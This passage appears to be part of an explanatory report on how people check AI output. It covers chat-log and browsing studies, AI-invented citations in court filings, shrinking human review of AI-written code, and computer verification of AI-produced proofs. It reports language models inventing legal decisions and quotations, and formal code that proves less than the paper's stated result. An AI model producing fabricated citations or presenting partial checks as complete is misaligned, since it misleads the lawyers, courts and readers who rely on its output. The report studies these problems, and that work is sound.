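A rough calculation from these rates suggests that people checked the answer in about 11 or 12 percent of qualifying replies and challenged it in about 17 percent, assuming that first replies follow the same pattern as later ones.

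People can check an answer in this sense without finding out whether it is correct. A user who asks "Are you sure?" gets another statement from the same model, which may repeat the mistake. A challenge may be better evidence of a real check, since the user may have read the notice first, but the user may also be wrong. Biswas and Lin did not assess whether the answers were correct, so their data cannot show whether people questioned wrong answers more often than right ones.

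The data don't show checks that users never mention. If an AI answers "Friday" and the user confirms it in a notice before asking the next question, the user still counts as accepting the answer. The data also leave out every answer that received no reply, including those that satisfied the user and those that the user went elsewhere to check.

The labels are somewhat uncertain. One person reviewed a sample and agreed with 89 percent of the checking labels, 92 percent of the challenging labels and 81 percent of the accepting labels. Mistakes in the accepting label matter most because it is by far the most common. If all of those mistakes were missed checks or challenges, the true share of replies that questioned the answer would be about 40 percent.

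Questioning was also concentrated in certain conversations. Among conversations with at least five qualifying replies, the tenth with the most questioning had it in more than 70 percent of replies. This group included 14.0 percent of the conversations that began with a request for technical help and 5.2 percent of those that began with a writing task. One possible reason is that people who follow technical advice soon find out if it fails, whereas they have no comparable test for a reworded paragraph.

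### Which answers people question

The recorded answers seldom contained anything to check them against. Nearly a third (31.9 percent) mentioned research, reports, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33 percent included a web address. The first figure is probably too high, because a small manual review found that about a third of the flagged phrases did not refer to an authority. After correcting for this, such mentions would still outnumber web addresses by about 16 to 1. Some users will have seen sources on screen that the released records do not include.

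Biswas and Lin then estimated how features of an answer were associated with the user's reply, adjusting for topic, model, answer length and the answer's place in the conversation. In the table, a value of 1.83 means that the ratio of checking replies to accepting replies was 83 percent higher when the answer had the feature.

| Feature of the answer | Checking relative to accepting | Challenging relative to accepting |
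|---|---|---|
| Declines a request | 1.83 | 2.09 |
| Includes a web address | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| States limits or conditions | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Suggests checking or seeking confirmation | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Mentions research, experts or another authority | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Expresses uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Expresses confidence | 0.96 | 1.08 |

The figures for web addresses come from a version of the analysis that adjusts only for the platform, not the exact model. The 0.96 for confidence is not statistically distinguishable from 1.

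Most features were associated with more checking and more challenging. None of these associations shows causation. For example, adding a link might not make people more careful, because a person who wants evidence is more likely both to have asked for a link and to keep asking questions afterwards. Some associations also vary with the setting. In conversations about technical help, expressions of uncertainty were associated with slightly more checking but less challenging. When an answer came with a record of the model's reasoning, the balance shifted towards challenging in ShareChat and towards checking in WildChat.

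The features are also poor predictors of how a person will reply. A statistical model using only these features distinguished the three kinds of reply with an AUC of 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. Adding the topic, the chatbot and other details raised this only to 0.62. The records lack most of what leads someone to question an answer, such as what they already know and what depends on the answer.

A second log study suggests that people question an AI less when it produces something that looks finished. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with its Claude models during one week in January 2026. In about one in eight, Claude produced a document, code or something similar. Users gave more detailed instructions in these conversations, but they were less likely to check facts (by 3.7 percentage points) or ask Claude to explain its reasoning (by 3.1 points).

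Anthropic suggests that people may not question polished AI work in a chat because it seems finished, or because they have tested it elsewhere. The second explanation is more plausible for code, which people can run. Chat logs may therefore understate how often people check AI answers, especially when the answers are easy to check.

### Clicks on sources in AI search

Browsing data can show whether people check an AI answer by opening its sources, which chat logs don't record. Google places an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above the results of many searches, with links to the pages it draws on. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) reports on the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, recorded by software they had agreed to install on their devices. Of their 68,879 different searches, 12,593 produced a summary.

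When a search results page had an AI summary, people clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1 percent of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of these visits, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without a summary. They ended their browsing session after 26 percent of visits to pages with a summary and 16 percent of visits to pages without one.

The 1 percent is a slight underestimate because Pew Research Center counted only the first three links in each summary. Pew also reran the searches the following month, so some summaries may have differed from the ones people saw. But even a figure several times higher would be far below the rate in Kim's experiment, where participants opened a link in a quarter of cases. Those participants had a question to answer and links in plain view, whereas on a phone Google's summary may show no sources until the user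 expands it.

Searches that produce summaries tend to be longer than other searches and are more often phrased as questions, which might itself explain why people click less. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, adjusted the same data for these differences and for each person's habits. People still clicked on results less often when a summary appeared, but the researchers do not claim that the summaries caused this.

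For an experiment reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google as their main search engine and had them install a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. More than 95 percent of participants, with or without AI Overviews, did not notice a change or were not sure.

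| | Summaries shown | Summaries hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search, where Google offered a summary | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click, where Google offered a summary | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks to outside websites per search, where it offered none | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The summaries reduced clicks to outside websites, excluding clicks on advertisements, by about 38 percent, or 39.8 percent according to a later article by the researchers in ProMarket. The reduction was nearly twice as large among people who had said beforehand that they were comfortable using AI tools. A third group used Google's conversational AI Mode and clicked less than people with ordinary Google, but this comparison is only suggestive because many in that group dropped out or found ways around the extension.

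Not all of these lost clicks would have been checks, because people without a summary open a page to find the answer and may never compare it with anything else. Agarwal and Sen also do not separate clicks on the summary's own sources from clicks on other results. Their experiment shows that most people who receive a summary open no outside page, though they may still notice if the short extracts under the other results contradict the summary.

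*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of AI Overviews on 3,481 medical questions, found that the summaries for 327 of them (9 percent) cited no sources. It also found that sources were missing more often when the question was longer, more complex or riskier, which is when a patient would have most reason to check. The other summaries cited 8.5 sources on average, so reading every source could take far longer than reading the summary.

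### What people say about their own checking

Surveys can capture checks that leave no trace in a chat log. Alongside their experiment on source and confidence labels, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults in May 2025 who used an AI system at least once a month. Of these, 39 said they never verified the answers, 14 said they always did, and the remaining 95 percent or so verified them some of the time.

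The most common methods people reported for checking AI answers were looking for more information online, reviewing the sources the AI provided and seeing what other people had written about the topic. The least common were asking the AI how confident it was and comparing several chatbots. Most of the checking they reported therefore happens outside the conversation, where chat logs do not record it.

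When asked why they checked AI answers, 58.5 percent said they wanted accurate information for themselves, 52.2 percent wanted to be sure before passing it on, and 38.9 percent mentioned important or high-stakes subjects. Their reasons for not checking are less clear. On a five-point agreement scale, they averaged 2.9 on whether fact-checking takes too much time and 2.7 on whether they were unsure how to do it, both slightly below the midpoint. They were almost exactly neutral about assuming that answers are accurate until proven otherwise.

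Interviews with eight other AI users suggest some reasons for these averages. One said she would click on a source but "probably would not want to" if she was in a rush, because of the extra work. She also assumed that when the AI stated high confidence, it had already checked its answer, so she did not need to. Someone who believes this would skip the check even if it took no time.

The survey and the browsing data could both be accurate, even though they seem to conflict, because a person who checks one answer in fifty can truthfully report checking some of the time. People may also overreport checking because they remember the times they checked better than the many times they didn't, or because they want to appear careful. Self-reports cannot show how many answers a person checked, whether they checked well enough to find an error, or whether the unchecked answers were right. Most respondents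 said they had received inaccurate information from a chatbot in the past month, but they could report only the errors they had noticed.

### Invented citations in court filings

Unlike most chatbot answers, a court filing stays on record, and other people have a reason to examine it. Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, and language models sometimes invent these, including names and quotations. Anyone can check whether a decision exists by searching for it in a legal database. Checking whether a real decision supports the argument takes longer, because someone has to read the decision.

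The risk has been public since at least June 2023, when a federal court in *Mata v. Avianca* sanctioned lawyers for submitting decisions invented by AI. Almost three years later, a prosecutor and a judge in Georgia both failed to catch invented cases in *Payne v. State*. A public database of such incidents, kept by the Paris researcher Damien Charlotin, lists two invented decisions and two misrepresented ones in that case. In May 2026, the Georgia Supreme Court vacated the trial court's order, sent the case back, and imposed a six-month suspension from appearing before it and 12 hours of further legal education.

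Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gives an estimate of 712 cases in Charlotin's database for late December 2025. Charlotin had identified 1,398 cases worldwide by early May 2026. By 10 October the total was 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal technology vendor Vaquill AI. The database therefore grew at a fairly steady rate of about five cases a day.

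Of the 50 most recent entries in early May, 28 concerned people representing themselves and 18 concerned lawyers. People without legal training may not know that a chatbot might invent a decision, or where to look one up. Lawyers should know both. The fines listed for lawyers in those entries ranged from $1,000 to $17,200, far more than the 50-cent bonus that was enough to reduce overreliance in the maze experiments.

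A lawyer who thinks AI is very unlikely to invent a case may see little reason to check that the case exists. It is easier to underestimate this risk with software built for legal research. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study in which such tools gave false information 17 to 33 percent of the time, and several of the filings in the database involved these tools.

People may also assume that someone else has checked. In a Delaware case described in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, three lawyers broke professional rules over a brief that contained invented authorities. One of them said he had received it at the last minute, and the judge fined only the other two. Some courts now require an explicit check. UNC Law Library mentions a new state rule under which filings must include verification that "the legal authorities identified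 exist and are accurately cited".

The database cannot show how often lawyers fail to check AI answers. It mainly includes cases where a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It leaves out filings without errors, including those where a lawyer caught an invented case in time, and filings with inventions that nobody noticed. Nobody can turn the 2,184 cases into a rate without knowing how many filings were prepared with AI. The list may be growing because people use AI more, because judges and opponents check more carefully, or both.

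### Which answers people choose to check

How much checkable advice helps in practice depends on how often people check it and which answers they check. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and a user who checks a wrong answer discovers the error 70 percent of the time. A user who checks every answer catches 70 errors, while one who checks 100 answers at random catches about seven. If the user is good at spotting doubtful answers, and the 100 they check include half of the errors, they catch 35.

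Chat logs and browsing data give some indication of how often people check AI answers, but they do not record which answers were wrong. They therefore cannot be used to distinguish a user who checks the most doubtful tenth of answers from one who checks a random tenth, although the first user catches five times as many errors with the same effort.

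## Reports from programming and mathematics, where output can be tested

A programmer can test an AI's code by running it, and a mathematician can have a computer check a proof step by step. By contrast, someone who doubts a chatbot's answer about an application deadline has to find the official notice, and browsing records suggest that few people look. If people and AI work better together when the AI's advice can be checked, programming and mathematics should provide some of the clearest examples. But when a computer can do the checking, a person may not be needed to do it.

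### What each kind of check leaves open

Suppose a telephone company wants to connect a group of towns as cheaply as possible and asks an AI for a program that chooses the cables. Computer scientists call the cheapest such network a minimum spanning tree. The company can check the program in four ways.

| Check | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Running the program | It finishes and gives an answer | Whether the answer is right |
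| Passing tests | It gives the expected answer on the chosen maps | All other maps, and whether the expected answers are right |
| Reading a proof | The method works on every map | Mistakes the reader overlooks, and whether the program follows the method |
| Having a computer check a formal proof | Every step follows by logic from the one before | Whether the statement in the code says what people meant |

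A computer can check whether a proposed cable network is the cheapest possible. It first confirms that the cables connect every town without forming a loop. It then compares the price of each unused cable with that of the most expensive cable on the network's route between the same two towns. If no unused cable is cheaper, no cheaper network exists. This settles the answer for one map, but a program that passes on a thousand maps may still fail on the next, so only a proof can show that it works on every map.

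*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Computers usually do the checking because there are so many steps. Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, is the most popular software for this among mathematicians. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) links to instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model verify their own results in Lean.

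Even if all four checks succeed, the company may have asked for the wrong network. A minimum spanning tree has no spare cables, so a single break cuts some towns off from the rest. If the company needed a network that could survive a break, no test or proof of the program would reveal the mistake.

### A company that doubled its code changes

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues usually review before it is merged into the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

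Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90 percent of them as AI-authored. He and colleagues attribute roughly a 1.5-fold increase to developers' own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, so its cause is unclear. The pull requests also became larger, which suggests developers were not just splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

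The number of people reviewing code grew much more slowly than the number of changes. The counts below are rough calculations from the published shares and the company-wide 3.1-fold growth in pull requests.

| Review | Share before | Share after | Of every 100 before | Of the 310 that replaced them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50% | 47% | 50 | 146 |
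| No person reviewed it | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
| An automated reviewer examined it | 19% | 84% | 19 | 260 |

People therefore commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. The last row overlaps with the others because many changes had both kinds of review.

This did not lead to a visible rise in mistakes. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly across the company, and developers did not open bug fixes more often than new features in the two weeks after an AI-authored change. Automated review may have caught what people would have caught. Alternatively, reversals may be too coarse a measure, since someone has to notice a fault before they can reverse the change that caused it, and fewer people were looking. He and colleagues say their measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain,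 and so can rule out only a sudden drop in quality.

Human review has also declined in open-source projects, whose code is public. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations on the code-sharing site GitHub. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, although this gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. *On Autopilot?* (2026) similarly found that most pull requests produced by a person working with an AI closed without an explicit review.

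People still do some of the work when an AI reviews code. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89 percent of developers reported checking whether an AI's comments on a change were valid. One participant did this by opening the code that the comment referred to.

### More code but not as many more releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise as much as coding activity either.

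Checking could explain part of the gap. In the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-authored changes took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author. They received about 9 percent more comments but went through no more rounds of revision, so the delay seems to come more from waiting for reviewers than from extra repairs. Human checking was therefore a constraint, but the company kept up by letting some work bypass human reviewers, and late in the study it began to approve some changes automatically.

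A gap of this size could arise even if checking were not the main constraint. Suppose that writing code is 36 percent of the work behind a release, and AI makes this part 2.8 times as fast. The whole job then takes 77 percent as long as before, which allows 30 percent more releases. The other 64 percent could be checking, but it could also be deciding what to build, agreeing on a design or waiting for another team. A team may also put more changes into each release instead of releasing more often. Given the download figures, demand for the software appears to be another limit, and faster checking would not increase it. To find out how much checking matters, researchers would need to record where changes wait between the first line of code and the release.

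### An algorithm whose main ideas came from an AI

In November 2026, *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) presented a method for finding a minimum spanning tree whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of possible links. Computer scientists had sought such a method for decades. They already had one that reaches this speed on average by making random choices, but the new method makes none.

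According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the three researchers wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". They used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify the work.

A computer can quickly confirm that a particular network is the cheapest, but verifying that the method is correct and fast on every possible map takes a proof. The researchers, as experts in the field, could read that proof. A telephone engineer could use the method and test its answers without being able to follow the argument for its speed.

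Whether this is complementary performance depends on whether the AI's argument was already correct. If it was, verifying it gave other people more reason to believe it but did not make it more correct. If it had a gap that the researchers repaired, the team did better than the AI alone. Simplifying and clarifying the argument also improves the result by another standard, because more people can understand and build on it.

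### How people checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero, which bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had made with the company's Claude models. He released it as about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper for people to read. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, as Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

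Nobody could have read this in a day, yet by the next day the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, had certified that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they established:

1. The formal statement is right. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted.
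2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof file.
3. The code proves that statement. Volunteers put Mathlib's version in a separate file, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's own checker accepted it, as did several independent checkers written in different programming languages.

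Using several checkers guards against a bug in any one of them, and Lean has had a bug that affected the soundness of its proofs. Two of the checkers also have a mathematical guarantee that they reject every false proof, assuming that set theory is sound. All of the checkers worked on an inert copy, so harmful code hidden in the original could not interfere.

Sutherland (2026) published results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* within hours of the release. All 175,187 parts of the code compiled, and one independent checker accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes. Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, a programming tool from the company whose models had helped produce the proof. That connection matters little, because the checkers are ordinary programs and many other people repeated the work.

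Checking the statement still required human understanding, but this was manageable because experts had vetted it beforehand. Eight days earlier, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had explained how easily this step can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*<sup>n</sup> + *b*<sup>n</sup> = *c*<sup>n</sup> when *n* is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean gives a false statement, because Lean counts zero among the natural numbers and setting *a*, *b* and *c* to zero satisfies the equation. No proof of that statement could compile, so the mistake would be noticed. A mistake that made a theorem too easy would be worse, because the proof would compile and prove the wrong thing.

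Some theorem statements are very long. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of a large family of mathematical structures. About 5,600 lines of code define the terms in its statement, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully.

A formal proof can also accompany a paper without proving the paper's main result. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, many with Lean code. By Buzzard's count, the code for about 38 of 290 theorems did not state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not said that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw only the words "checked in Lean" could easily assume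 that it did.

### Why a conference asks authors for a video

A computer can certify a proof that no person understands. After the October release, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz tried to read OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a problem she had worked on for years. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), written by her husband, quotes her as saying that the paper was "impossible to read" without AI help. She asked the model Astra what one component of the proof was meant to achieve, and it assembled an answer from claims throughout the paper. The proof comes with Lean code, so her difficulty was in understanding it, not only in deciding whether to believe it.

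The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027 in response to such work. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* argues that AI has made it much easier to solve important problems without understanding them or knowing why they matter. The organisers worry about talks where "the authors cannot answer basic questions about their paper". They also expected far more submissions than the roughly 800 received in each of the previous two years, and STOC's public list for 2027 has 1,665.

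Each submission therefore needs a video in which at least one author explains the problem, the main results and the ideas behind the proofs. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should last 20 to 30 minutes, and an author must give the talk themselves, although AI may help with the slides. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject even a technically strong paper for a poor talk.

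The video is a check on the authors and gives only indirect evidence about the proof, since someone can explain a false argument fluently or a correct one badly. The rules let reviewers use language models to help check correctness, while STOC's call for papers requires every listed author to be human and makes the authors responsible for the submission. The organisers want a correct result and, separately, a person who understands it.

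### When the AI can run the check itself

Fok and Weld's argument relies on answers that are hard to find but easy to check. If a computer can do the checking, an AI can produce many answers, discard those that fail and show a person only one that passes. Suppose an AI writes a correct program on 20 percent of its attempts, and a perfect test rejects every wrong one. The AI has an 89 percent chance of producing a correct program within ten attempts, and a nearly 99 percent chance within twenty. A person who checks a program that passed the test will find nothing to correct.

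Most tests are imperfect, and this leaves more for people to do. Suppose that 5 percent of wrong programs pass. The share of passing programs that are correct is then

*p* / (*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*))

where *p* is the share of attempts that are correct. The table gives the result for an easier and a harder task, again with invented numbers.

| Task | Correct attempts per 1,000 | Wrong attempts that pass | Share of passing programs that are correct |
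|---|---|---|---|
| Easier (*p* = 20%) | 200 | 40 | 83% |
| Harder (*p* = 1%) | 10 | about 50 | 17% |

More attempts raise the chance that some program will pass, but they do not improve these shares. On the harder task, most of the programs that pass are wrong. The problem may be worse when the AI also writes the tests, because the same misunderstanding of the task can then affect both.

A person can help here by noticing what the tests miss, for example that the cheapest network has no spare cables. This suggests a narrower version of the main claim, in which a person's checking improves the team's performance only where the person can catch errors that automatic checks miss. When a machine can fully check the advice, complementary performance may be hard to find, because the AI alone can already be right nearly every time.

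People may also contribute by choosing the problem, deciding what would count as a solution, guiding the search and taking responsibility for using the solution. Torres cites a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt, with Alpöge's months of expert-guided work using Claude. The contrast suggests that guidance may matter on the hardest problems, but the models and the problems both differed.

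AI models can also help check people's work. On the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the hypothesis, written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. Torres notes that about eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models.

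None of these reports compares a team with the AI alone on the same work. He et al. compare the output of developers who use AI with those developers' earlier output, which can show augmentation in the amount of code but not complementary performance. The mathematical reports describe single successes and do not show what the same model would have achieved alone.

To make the comparison, a company could take AI-written code changes that have passed every automatic check, merge a random half directly, and have a human review the other half first. Counting the faults in each half over the following year would show how many errors the reviewers had prevented. In mathematics, researchers could have an AI with a proof checker work on a set of open problems, with and without an expert guiding it, and use the same amount of computing in both cases.
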